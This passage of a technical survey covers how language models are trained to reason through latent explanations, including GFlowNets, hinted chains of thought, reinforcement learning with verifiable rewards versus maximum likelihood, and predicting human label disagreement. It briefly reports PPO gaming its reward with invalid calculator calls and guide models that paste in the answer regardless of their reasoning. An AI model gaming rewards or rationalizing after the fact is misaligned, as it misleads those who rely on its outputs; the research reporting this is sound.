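Hu and colleagues train the language model itself to draw explanations from the posterior. They use a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to a given reward. The reward for an explanation is the joint probability p(z,y|x), which is proportional to the posterior, so a fully trained sampler draws from the posterior without summing over all explanations.

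The training loss avoids that sum by comparing ratios. Take an unfinished explanation and a longer version of it, and suppose the model could stop at either point. If R is the reward and q(z) the probability of writing z and then stopping, a perfect sampler satisfies

q(longer) / q(shorter) = R(longer) / R(shorter)

The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, summed over all pairs of stopping points. The unknown total would appear in both rewards, so it cancels. After training, the model needs only one left-to-right pass per sample. This is called amortized inference, because the compute-heavy search happens once, during training.

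Training a model to match a distribution differs from training it to maximize a reward. In one experiment, GPT-J was asked for random whole numbers up to 100. Before fine-tuning, it produced some numbers far more often than others. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, trained it to produce valid numbers, but the imbalance remained because every valid number received the same reward. With GFlowNet training, which aims to match a distribution, the divergence from uniform fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

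For text classification, Hu and colleagues used SUBJ, a set of sentences about films labeled as subjective or objective. At test time, their sampler generated ten explanations for each sentence, and they predicted the label by majority vote over the ten resulting labels.

| Method (accuracy on SUBJ) | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
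| Training on direct answers | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then training on its explanations | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |

Latent explanations helped most when labels were scarce and gave no advantage with 50 labels. The comparison combines two changes, the learned explanations and the vote over ten of them, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed.

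The gains were larger on sums and differences of several numbers, where the model could use a calculator that handles only two numbers at a time. The training problems had three or four numbers. On new problems with three, four and five numbers, the GFlowNet scored 95.2%, 75.4% and 40.7%, while supervised training scored 72.1%, 19.6% and 12.8%. PPO scored 30.6%, 13.7% and 5.6%, because it found sequences that earned a high reward without being valid calculator calls. The GFlowNet did have slightly more than labels to learn from, since it started from 50 worked solutions in addition to 1,000 problems with answers.

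Hu and colleagues expect TRICE and similar methods to do poorly when correct explanations are hard to find, but they didn't run a direct comparison. Later work has extended GFlowNets to other problems, including mathematics, puzzles and questions about images. One of these papers, *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026), trains a sampler for a posterior over explanations, but at test time it returns the answer from the highest-scoring sample instead of averaging over samples.

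### Guides that paste in the answer

Before settling on TRICE, Phan and colleagues tried using a guide and ran into two characteristic failures. They used reweighted wake-sleep, which draws several explanations from the guide, gives them importance weights, and trains both the guide and the model on the weighted set.

The first failure was that explanations shrank until they were empty. An explanation's importance weight is the product, over its tokens, of the model's probability for each token divided by the guide's. These factors average one under the guide, but most are slightly below one and a few are very large. If a typical factor is 0.98, an explanation of 20 tokens gets a weight of 0.67 and one of 200 tokens gets 0.018. Shorter explanations therefore typically get more weight even when they are no better, so both networks learn to write less and less.

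Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the second failure appeared. The guide reasoned almost exactly as the model would without the answer, then wrote the correct answer at the end regardless of its reasoning. For the kettle message, such a guide might write that the customer is happily confirming a delivery, but then conclude that the message is a complaint.

The group measured this by splitting the divergence between guide and model at the start of the final answer. The reasoning before that point accounted for about 0.61 nats and the answer section for about 42.5. The guide hadn't learned to reason backwards from the answer at all, since its reasoning was typically less than twice as probable under the guide as under the model. Its answer section was typically more than a billion billion times as probable under the guide.

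The true posterior contains almost no such explanations, since the model would rarely write them itself, so importance weighting should in principle suppress them. But the weights are rescaled to sum to one within each set of samples. If every sample in a set has a pasted answer, training still reinforces the least bad of them.

### What hinted explanations do to a model

A hint can spoil even explanations that read well and end correctly, not only those that paste in the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write chains of thought for 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only the correct chains from each prompt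 and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

| Test | Trained on chains written without the answer | Trained on chains written toward the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

The untrained model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on the first set didn't reduce accuracy, while training on the second reduced it a lot. The second set's chains were shorter, but training on the first set's chains cut to the same length still gave 95.0%. Chains written toward the answer often state it early, which seems to cause most of the drop. Lee and colleagues took the 438 chains that gave the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning and deleted only the line where it first appeared. With this edit, accuracy on MATH-500 after training rose from 64.2% to 88.8%.

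This result supports the distinction between the posterior and a hinted prompt, although it may look like evidence against training on the posterior, which also depends on the answer. Writing chains without the answer and keeping the correct ones is rejection sampling, so the harmless set comes approximately from the model's posterior. The harmful set comes from a hinted prompt, which only imitates a posterior. A filter for correct answers can't separate the two sets, because every chain in both passes it.

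The result also applies to STaR's use of hints. Giving the answer only for problems that the model had failed still lowered the score by 4.0 points. But models trained on the two sets scored about the same on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, where the task is to choose from a list, as in text classification. Both test knowledge and science, so they don't show whether giving the answer does harm when the task is to classify ambiguous messages.

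### Keeping the guide honest

The wording of the hint greatly affects accuracy. When Lee and colleagues showed the model the answer but told it to derive it first, MATH-500 accuracy recovered from 78.9% to 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions brought it to 93.7% and 94.3%.

Telling the model to hide the answer works less well. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much more predictable each token of an explanation becomes when the model can see the answer. An instruction not to reveal the answer slightly reduced the number of answer words in the text but raised this measure of the explanation's dependence on the answer from 47.5 to 52.5 on the paper's scale. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it.

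The alternative has the model first write a skeleton, a list of abstract steps such as "calculate the ratio" without the result, and then fill it in. This lowered the dependence to 33.3. Training Qwen3-8B on skeleton-based explanations from a specially trained teacher raised its score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, to 59.5, compared with 50.8 for ordinary hinted explanations. On AIME 2025, it scored 44.2%, compared with 33.3% for ordinary hinted explanations, but it had scored 70.0% before either training. Some of this loss probably comes from the training data, which had little competition mathematics, but the skeleton clearly didn't remove the problem.

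Other methods change the training objective. Zhou and colleagues use a forward KL, which trains the guide to imitate only unhinted chains and so discourages pasting. They also replace the product of token ratios in the importance weights with their geometric mean to reduce noise. This introduces some bias, but it removes most of the advantage of short explanations, because if a typical ratio is 0.98, the geometric mean is about 0.98 at any length.

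Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, generate half of their explanations from the question alone and half from a prompt that puts the answer first. A penalty keeps the mixture close to what the model writes without the answer. They argue that the reverse KL alone isn't enough. It keeps the guide away from explanations the model would never write, but it doesn't make the guide cover everything the model will write at test time.

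Wen and colleagues' method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on nine benchmarks from 37.8% to 50.2%. The best competing method reached 47.9%, and one that samples only with the answer reached 47.8%. Sampling half the chains from the question alone and half with the answer worked better than taking 90% from either source. When 90% came from the question alone, the chains became shorter, as in the collapse that Phan and colleagues saw. Wen and colleagues give a different cause, which is that better answers were hard to find, so the model reduced its penalty by writing less.

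*Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) uses both directions of the KL divergence. One trains the model to match the guide's reasoning, and the other limits the guide to reasoning the model could produce without the answer.

A text classifier can often avoid these difficulties by not using a guide. When there are only a few possible labels, even a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.05 comes up after 20 attempts on average, so rejection sampling is practical. However, spurious explanations are more likely to be accepted. With two equally common labels, an explanation that has nothing to do with the message is accepted about half the time. Phan and colleagues found spurious explanations much more often on BBH, where many tasks are multiple choice, than on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number.

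## How reinforcement learning relates to the marginal likelihood

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which makes no mention of latent variables. The model samples several chains of thought for a training question. An automatic check gives each chain a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training makes the rewarded chains more probable. If y* is the correct answer, the expected reward for one question is

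Σ_z p(z|x) p(y*|x,z) = p(y*|x)

The expected reward is the marginal probability of the correct answer, p. RLVR therefore averages over explanations during training, even if the finished model writes only one. For the kettle message, which was filed as a complaint, the expected reward is 0.60.

TRICE and related methods maximize ln p instead. For a single question the goal is the same, because ln p rises whenever p does, but the goals differ when one model has to learn from many questions at once.

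### Weighting questions by accuracy

The gradient of ln p is ∇p / p, so

∇p = p ∇ ln p

Compared with maximum likelihood, RLVR multiplies each question's contribution by p, the model's current accuracy on it. A question the model solves 1% of the time gets one fiftieth the weight of one it solves half the time. Zhou and colleagues derive the same factor differently, by showing that each RLVR update moves the model towards the posterior over explanations with a strength proportional to p. They describe this as a bias towards easier questions.

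GRPO, one of the most widely used RLVR algorithms, divides the rewards for a question by their standard deviation, which is √(p(1−p)) for rewards of 0 and 1. Its weight relative to maximum likelihood is therefore √(p/(1−p)). This down-weights hard questions less than unscaled rewards would, but it also gives very large weights to questions the model almost always gets right.

### The logarithm as a mixture of pass@k

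The series for ln(1 − u) is −u − u²/2 − u³/3 and so on. Setting u = 1 − p gives

ln p = −Σ_k (1−p)^k / k

where k runs from 1 to infinity. Here (1−p)^k is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. One minus this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Taking gradients on both sides gives

∇ ln p = Σ_k (1/k) ∇ pass@k

RLVR keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms matter when correct answers are rare. At p = 0.01, a small increase in p raises pass@100 by about 37 times that increase, while at p = 0.5 the same increase has practically no effect on pass@100.

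*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) turns this series into a training method, MaxRL. The model samples N chains, of which K are correct. Basic reinforcement learning adds up the gradients of the correct chains' log-probabilities and divides by N, whereas MaxRL divides by K. If two of 16 chains are correct, MaxRL gives each correct chain a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/16.

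This small change is enough because, as in rejection sampling, the average gradient of the correct chains has the expected value ∇ ln p. That average exists only if at least one chain is correct, which happens with probability pass@N. The expected update is therefore pass@N × ∇ ln p, which is exactly the sum of the first N terms of the series. In ordinary RLVR, extra samples only reduce noise, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to the likelihood. (The version that Tajwar and colleagues actually run also subtracts the average gradient of all N chains to reduce noise, and skips questions without a correct chain. It matches the first N − 1 terms.)

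The next table shows how much each method weighs a question, where maximum likelihood gives every question a weight of 1.

| Method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR on expected reward | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| GRPO | 0.10 | 1.00 | 9.95 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MaxRL, 128 terms | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### What MaxRL achieved

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could compute the exact likelihood for comparison. They rewarded a network for sampling the right class. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved on its low initial accuracy, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed exact maximum likelihood training.

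The other tests used sampled solutions. On a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with four attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128. RLOO is a standard method that maximizes expected reward. On GSM8K, a model with 360 million parameters was trained for up to 50 passes over the same questions. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and finished with a higher pass@1.

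The largest experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the original model's in seven of eight comparisons. It needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@k. This reduction assumes a perfect checker that can pick out the one correct solution, so it doesn't apply directly to voting or averaging.

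The reweighting probably helps a text classifier less. With two labels, a model seldom gives the correct one a probability as low as 1%, so the weights in the table differ much less.

### Is the logarithm the right function?

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that many RLVR algorithms maximize the average of some increasing function of p. Plain reinforcement learning uses p itself, training on the correct samples uses nearly ln p, and GRPO uses approximately arcsin √p. They see no reason to prefer any of these to p. If a model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, all the functions have the same optimum, and the choice affects only the path towards it. They add that ln p is a likelihood in the usual sense only when a question has a single correct answer. (Classification with one recorded label per text meets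 that condition.)

In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) asks which function works best with a limited number of samples and training steps. The paper replaces the factor 1/p in the likelihood gradient with 1/p^γ, so that γ = 0 gives ordinary RLVR, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and larger values give hard questions even more weight. If one chain in 16 is correct, the method multiplies that chain's gradient by 1/16 when γ = 0, by 1 when γ = 1, and by 8.5 when γ = 2. A large update based on a single lucky chain is noisy, and Zheng's variance formula shows that the noise grows with γ.

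Zheng also compares updates of equal length. If the goal is pass@1, the best single small step uses γ = 0, because a quantity rises fastest along its own gradient. Any advantage of maximum likelihood must therefore build up over many steps, which fits MaxRL's slow start and better finish on GSM8K. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the measure of success, the questions and the noise. The paper supports this with theory and stylized examples, not training runs.

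Classification gives a stronger reason to care about the function. Davis and Recht's argument about a shared optimum holds only if a model can be right every time, which is impossible when some texts are ambiguous. Suppose 60% of messages worded like the kettle message are complaints and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the rest. If q is the model's marginal probability of "complaint" and h is the function, training maximizes 0.6 h(q) + 0.4 h(1−q). We find the best q by setting the derivative to zero or, if it is never zero, by checking the endpoints.

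| Function h(p) | Method | Best q |
|---|---|---|
| p | RLVR on expected reward | 1.00 |
| arcsin √p | GRPO | 1.00 |
| −(1−p) − (1−p)²/2 | MaxRL, two terms | 0.80 |
| arcsin √p + √(p(1−p)) | GRPO scaled by 1 − p | 0.60 |
| ln p | Maximum likelihood | 0.60 |

The first row is the payment rule that made the weather forecaster exaggerate, so a model that maximizes expected reward should assign probability 1 to the most likely label. GRPO has the same flaw with two labels, because arcsin √q and arcsin √(1−q) always add up to π/2. MaxRL's optimum quickly approaches the true probability as terms are added, and with 16 terms it is 0.60 to two decimal places.

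The fourth row comes from Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. They analyze a common adjustment that multiplies GRPO's updates by the failure rate 1 − p, so that training concentrates on hard questions. They show that this adds √(p(1−p)) to the objective, and interpret the addition as a way to keep some probability on other answers. With two labels, it also turns the objective into a proper scoring rule. (These are ideal optima, without the clipping and penalties that real training includes.)

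*SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among listed options, corrects the reward directly by subtracting the probability the model gave to its sampled answer. This penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, and on average the updates reduce the Brier score. Across three training runs, accuracy was 71.6% to 71.7%, close to the 71.3% to 72.6% from ordinary supervised training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller than with supervised training in all three runs.

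### Rewards from the probability of a reference answer

VeriFree, a 2025 method, replaces the automatic check with the model's label probabilities. It samples a chain z and uses p(y*|x,z), the probability of the reference answer y* after that chain, as the reward. The expected reward is still p, but without the noise from sampling an answer.

Whether a probability-based reward is better than a checker depends on how many ways there are to write a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues show that with a single correct wording, the probability-based estimate has no variance for a given chain. With many correct wordings, one reference answer covers only a small part of the total, and a checker usually has the lower worst-case variance. A classifier with fixed labels has one correct wording, so probability-based rewards suit it well.

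Other methods use logarithms, and their objective depends on whether they take the logarithm before or after averaging. Training with ln p(y*|x,z) as the reward for each chain maximizes the average of the log. JEPO, another 2025 method, takes the log of the mean probability over a group of chains, which approaches the log of the average as the group grows. These are the values for the kettle message, filed as a complaint.

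| Reward | What training maximizes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | Average probability | 0.600 |
| Probability of the answer (VeriFree) | Average probability | 0.600 |
| Log-probability of the answer | Average of the log | −0.695 |
| Log of the mean over four chains (JEPO) | Between the two logs | −0.549 |
| MaxRL with unlimited chains | Log of the average | −0.511 |

The log of the average allows different chains to lead to different label distributions as long as their average is right, which suits a system that will average over chains. The average of the log pushes every chain towards the same label distribution, as does the separate scoring that Gao and colleagues used.

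### Comparing the rewards

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested these rewards on Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. The table shows Qwen's results on DeepScaleR, a set of math problems with short answers. The log-probabilities are in nats per token of the correct answer.

| Training | Accuracy, most probable answer | Accuracy, sampled answer | Log-probability, one chain | Log-probability, 32 chains averaged |
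|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 11.0 | −2.57 | – |
| Correct or incorrect | 38.3 | 38.6 | −3.55 | −2.38 |
| Probability of the answer | 38.7 | 36.8 | −2.73 | −1.68 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 37.9 | 25.8 | −0.59 | −0.56 |
| Direct answers, no chain | 11.5 | 6.5 | −0.76 | – |

All three rewards led to about the same accuracy when the model returned its most probable answer, but the probabilities it assigned were very different. Rewarding the model only for whether its answer was correct almost tripled accuracy, yet left the correct answer with a lower log-probability than before training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that this reward barely changes when the probability of the correct answer drops from 0.01 to 0, while the logarithm changes greatly.

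The last two columns show the effect of averaging. Averaging over 32 chains instead of using one improved the log-probability by 1.17 nats for the model trained on whether its answers were correct. The improvement was only 0.03 nats for the model trained on log-probabilities, because its chains already agreed well. But the first model's average over 32 chains was still much worse than a single chain from the second, because averaging can't correct overconfidence that the chains share.

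With the log-probability reward, accuracy fell to 25.8% when the model sampled its answer. This matters little for a classifier that uses the whole label distribution. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested JEPO only with groups of four chains. It did about as well as the log-probability reward, so they considered its extra complexity unjustified.

They also tested two kinds of tasks without a checkable answer, mathematical proofs and open-ended instructions. The probability of reproducing a whole reference proof is close to zero after any chain, so the models learned almost nothing about proofs from VeriFree's reward. Training with log-probability rewards matched training on direct answers, but mainly because the models stopped reasoning. On proofs, Qwen's chains shrank from about 226 tokens to 5, including formatting. In the untrained models, shorter chains tended to go with a higher log-probability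 for the answer, which may have started the shrinking. Penalizing short chains preserved the reasoning but made the results worse. However, JEPO's original paper reported an eventual gain over direct training on long answers, after about ten times as much training, so the collapse may not be inevitable.

### Does RLVR narrow the range of reasoning?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable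 at finding solutions it could already reach, but does not teach it new ones.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so Yue and colleagues read the chains for the hardest GSM8K questions that the models had solved. The original model had a valid chain for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain the result there.

*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) tests this more directly by examining the texts themselves. It trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and a related algorithm, and found that the chains for any given question became more alike in wording, logic and meaning as training went on.

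Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what it means. If one of eight training attempts is correct, p is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already practically 1. Further training can hardly raise it, but still concentrates probability on the chains that the model samples most. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

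Chen and colleagues also found that some questions the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more questions stopped being solvable, which hid these gains. When they trained only on questions with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. RLVR can therefore extend the range of questions a model solves, at least for the seven-billion-parameter models they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families, but it used guidance from a teacher, which can supply reasoning that the original model lacked.

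Expected reward, like the marginal likelihood, depends only on the total probability of the correct chains, so maximizing it doesn't require narrower reasoning. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) shows that if training also penalizes distance from the original model, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which preserves their relative frequencies. The narrowing probably comes from the training process, because chains that are already common are sampled more often and therefore reinforced more. The practical advantage of maximum likelihood is that it gives relatively less weight to questions the model already answers reliably.

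### What this means for later averaging

Pass@k is a poor guide to how well averaging will work. If a model solves a question 2% of the time, its pass@256 is above 99%, but a vote over those 256 answers will usually be wrong. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 70% barely changes pass@256, but if there are only two possible answers, the vote goes from usually wrong to usually right. RLVR can therefore lower pass@256 and improve voting at the same time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated sampling and self-consistency are most valuable on the questions a model stops solving after RLVR. This is convincing when a checker can find a rare correct answer, but a vote benefits only if the correct answer is already close to winning.

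Tajwar and colleagues found that GRPO and RLOO pushed the model's accuracy on individual questions towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept a broad range of values in between. This finding is more worrying for averaging label probabilities, because a classifier trained with GRPO or RLOO may give the same label after nearly every chain, even for an ambiguous message. Averaging a hundred of its chains would then return a probability near 0 or 1 rather than the 0.60 that the evidence supports.

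Training for variety helps with part of this problem. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards sets of responses instead of single ones. A set's score is its average reward multiplied by the diversity of its reasoning strategies, as judged by a second language model. The method raised pass@k by up to 20% on mathematics tests, and its models gained more from majority voting as the number of samples grew. But different strategies can all lead to the same label, which leaves the marginal prediction as extreme as before, so a classifier for ambiguous texts needs a reward that also scores its probabilities properly.

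## Labels on which people disagree

Suppose 100 people label the kettle message and 60 of them call it a complaint. This split is a human label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label for the same item. A shop that wants to know how people read such messages needs to predict this split, which would stay the same even if the customer later said more. The correct answer here is 0.60 itself, whereas in the earlier examples 0.60 was a probability that expressed uncertainty about which label was correct.

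Items on which people disagree are the hardest test of the single-explanation assumption. An annotator who reads the message as a friendly confirmation hasn't made a mistake that a better explanation would correct, so a model that writes only about the wedding present leaves out a reason some people had. Accuracy doesn't show this omission, because "complaint" is the most probable label whether its probability is 0.90 or 0.60, but a distance between distributions does. If the first kettle table gives the shares of people who hold each reading, the marginal prediction matches the human split exactly. A prediction from one sampled explanation has an average squared distance of 0.0975 from that split, which is the variance across explanations.

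### Why annotators choose different labels

In natural language inference (NLI), annotators decide whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked 48 people to label 122 premise-hypothesis pairs and explain their own choices, whereas the annotators of e-SNLI had to justify a label that someone else had chosen.

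In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos, arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance.

| Label | Share | Reasons annotators gave |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.4 | "Most pundits" could mean a very large following |
| Neutral | 0.3 | "Most" could be two pundits out of three |
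| | | Pundits may follow him for some other reason |
| Contradiction | 0.3 | One event wouldn't win him a large following overnight |

The two reasons for choosing neutral have little in common, since one is doubt about the size of the following and the other is doubt about its cause. Jiang and colleagues found clearly different reasons behind the same label in 16 of the 122 pairs, or about 13%. In another of these pairs, the premise is that the speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator chose contradiction because the premise is about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer.

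If each annotator acts on one explanation, the human label distribution is a sum over explanations, each weighted by the share of annotators who had it in mind. The data roughly support this. Annotators could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of responses, so most of the variation came from differences between annotators rather than from undecided individuals. A little of the variation was noise, because in six responses the annotator had misread the sentences.

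### A reason for every label

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, tested whether explanations help a model predict the whole distribution of labels. They prompted a version of GPT-3 with 16 example pairs, including human explanations and label distributions. For a new pair, GPT-3 explained why the hypothesis could be true, why it could be false and why it could be either, and then gave a probability for each of the three labels. Although the explanations came first, GPT-3 wrote each one for a particular label.

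The table uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels.

| Method | Jensen–Shannon distance | KL divergence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain, then predict | 0.272 | 0.682 | 0.899 |
| Predict, then explain | 0.278 | 0.982 | 0.618 |
| Predict only | 0.284 | 1.302 | 0.579 |
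| Predict only, with 16 more examples | 0.268 | 1.147 | 0.646 |
| Always one third for each label | 0.285 | 0.348 | 1.098 |
| All probability on the majority label | 0.363 | 4.066 | 0 |

Predictions made after explaining were slightly closer to the distributions of human labels than predictions made without explaining. But the difference is smaller than the variation between test splits, and extra examples without explanations worked at least as well. Jiang and colleagues don't trust the KL divergence, which seems to show a larger gain, because it heavily penalizes probabilities near zero and therefore ranks the constant prediction best.

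The increase in entropy is more informative. Without explanations, GPT-3 wrongly gave at least one label a probability of zero on 40% of the pairs. Writing a reason for each label spread the probability over more labels, sometimes too many. For 32 of 70 pairs in one test split, at least one explanation was implausible or misdescribed the text. GPT-3 gave the labels with these bad explanations an average probability of 0.19, but on average only 10% of human annotators chose them.

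The paper on ecologically valid explanations used a different test, in which GPT-3 had to name every label that more than 20% of annotators chose. It got the whole set right for 25.3% of pairs when it only predicted, and for 19.9% when it explained first. The generated explanations were also less varied than the human ones. For the Stephanopoulos pair, both generated explanations printed in the paper are about whether "most" implies "large", and neither is about why pundits follow him.

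### Model-written explanations as substitutes for human ones

Human explanations are expensive to collect, so *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used explanations written by models. It tested this on 341 pairs from ChaosNLI, a data set in which 100 people labeled each pair. Given a pair and a label, a model listed all the reasons it could find for that label. Some of these explanations were then added to a second prompt, and the model's probabilities for the three answer options were its prediction.

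The group chose the explanations in two ways. The label-free version took one explanation for each of the three labels. The label-guided version matched the explanations to the labels that four experts had given the same pair. If three experts had chosen entailment and one neutral, the prompt contained three explanations for entailment and one for neutral.

| Explanations in the prompt | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
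|---|---|---|
| None | 0.262 | 0.263 |
| Human | 0.250 | 0.207 |
| Model-written, label-free | 0.278 | 0.242 |
| Model-written, label-guided | 0.247 | 0.209 |

(These are Jensen–Shannon distances from the ChaosNLI distributions. The four expert labels alone, treated as a distribution, have a distance of 0.282.)

Label-guided explanations from a model worked about as well as human ones. Label-free explanations helped GPT-4o less and made Llama's predictions worse. In the sum over explanations, the label-free prompt supplies plausible values of z but no information about their weights, and giving one explanation per label suggests that all three labels are equally common. Even four human labels give a rough estimate of the weights.

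To test whether only the labels matter, Chen and colleagues replaced the human explanations with model-written ones for unrelated pairs, keeping the same labels. Llama's predictions got much worse, so the content matters too. But the model reads all the explanations at once and produces one distribution instead of summing over them, and nothing forces it to give each explanation its proper weight.

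### Several explanations in one long chain

A reasoning model's chain of thought can contain explanations for several labels, even though its final answer gives only one. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a test of social common sense. Ash failed a test, retook it and "redeemed themselves", and the question is how Ash will feel. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought contains reasons for "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud" and describes all three as possible, but its final answer is "accomplished".

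The group's method recovers them in three steps:

1. A reasoning model writes its chain without seeing any label.
2. Language models extract the statements that support or oppose each option.
3. Two programs that split text into clauses help match each statement to the exact passage in the chain, which removes paraphrases and inventions.

A smaller model then predicts the label distribution from the question and the extracted statements. These are the results on 500 NLI pairs with Qwen2.5-7B as the smaller model. Kendall's τ measures how well the predicted ranking of the labels matches the human ranking, and a value of 1 is a perfect match.

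| Statements provided | Jensen–Shannon distance | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.264 | 0.497 |
| Supporting statements from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.255 | 0.605 |
| Supporting statements from QwQ-32B | 0.253 | 0.610 |
| Human explanations | 0.246 | 0.741 |

The extracted reasons improved the distance about half as much as human explanations did. They also did better than explanations that a model wrote directly for each label. Supporting statements were more useful than opposing ones, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to vague language in the parts of the chains that argue against an option.

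They emphasize rankings because exact shares depend on who does the labeling. Among 15 pairs that appear in four NLI data sets with different annotators, only 2.2% of comparisons between data sets gave identical shares, while 43.3% gave the same ranking. Two of these data sets have four or five annotators per pair, so exact matches would be rare even if all the annotators came from the same population.

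### What the chain decides

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the label distributions of seven open reasoning models before and after a long chain of thought. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and data set, the model's distribution was closer to that of 100 annotators after the chain. On one data set, Qwen3-30B's distribution moved closer even though its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%.

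To separate the effect of the chain from that of the model reading it, researchers gave each model the chains that the others had written. Which model wrote the chain explained about 99% of the differences in accuracy, but only 9% to 22% of the differences in distance from the human distribution. Which model read the chain explained 68% to 83% of the differences in distance. The chain's effect on accuracy rose most sharply near the end of the text. On one data set, the chain explained 65% of the differences in accuracy after nine tenths of the text and 99.5% after all of it, probably because chains usually end by stating an answer.

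Chen and colleagues conclude that the chain determines the top label and the model's own tendencies determine how the remaining probability is spread. But their analysis used averages over whole data sets, and two sets of chains could lead to very different distributions for individual texts and still have the same average distance. The result shows that changing the source of the chains has little effect on the overall fit, but a chain could still affect the less probable labels of a particular text.

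### Judges that give scores

Many developers use language models as judges to score or compare other models' answers. People often disagree about the quality of an answer, so a judge's label distribution may contain information that its most probable score leaves out. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most probable score (the mode) with the mean of the distribution. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

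Most of this advantage comes from ties. Suppose a judge gives one answer a score of 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a score of 7 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. Both modes are 7, but the means are 7.4 and 6.2. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the modes tied on 35% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B. The better answer had the higher mean in 69% of those ties.

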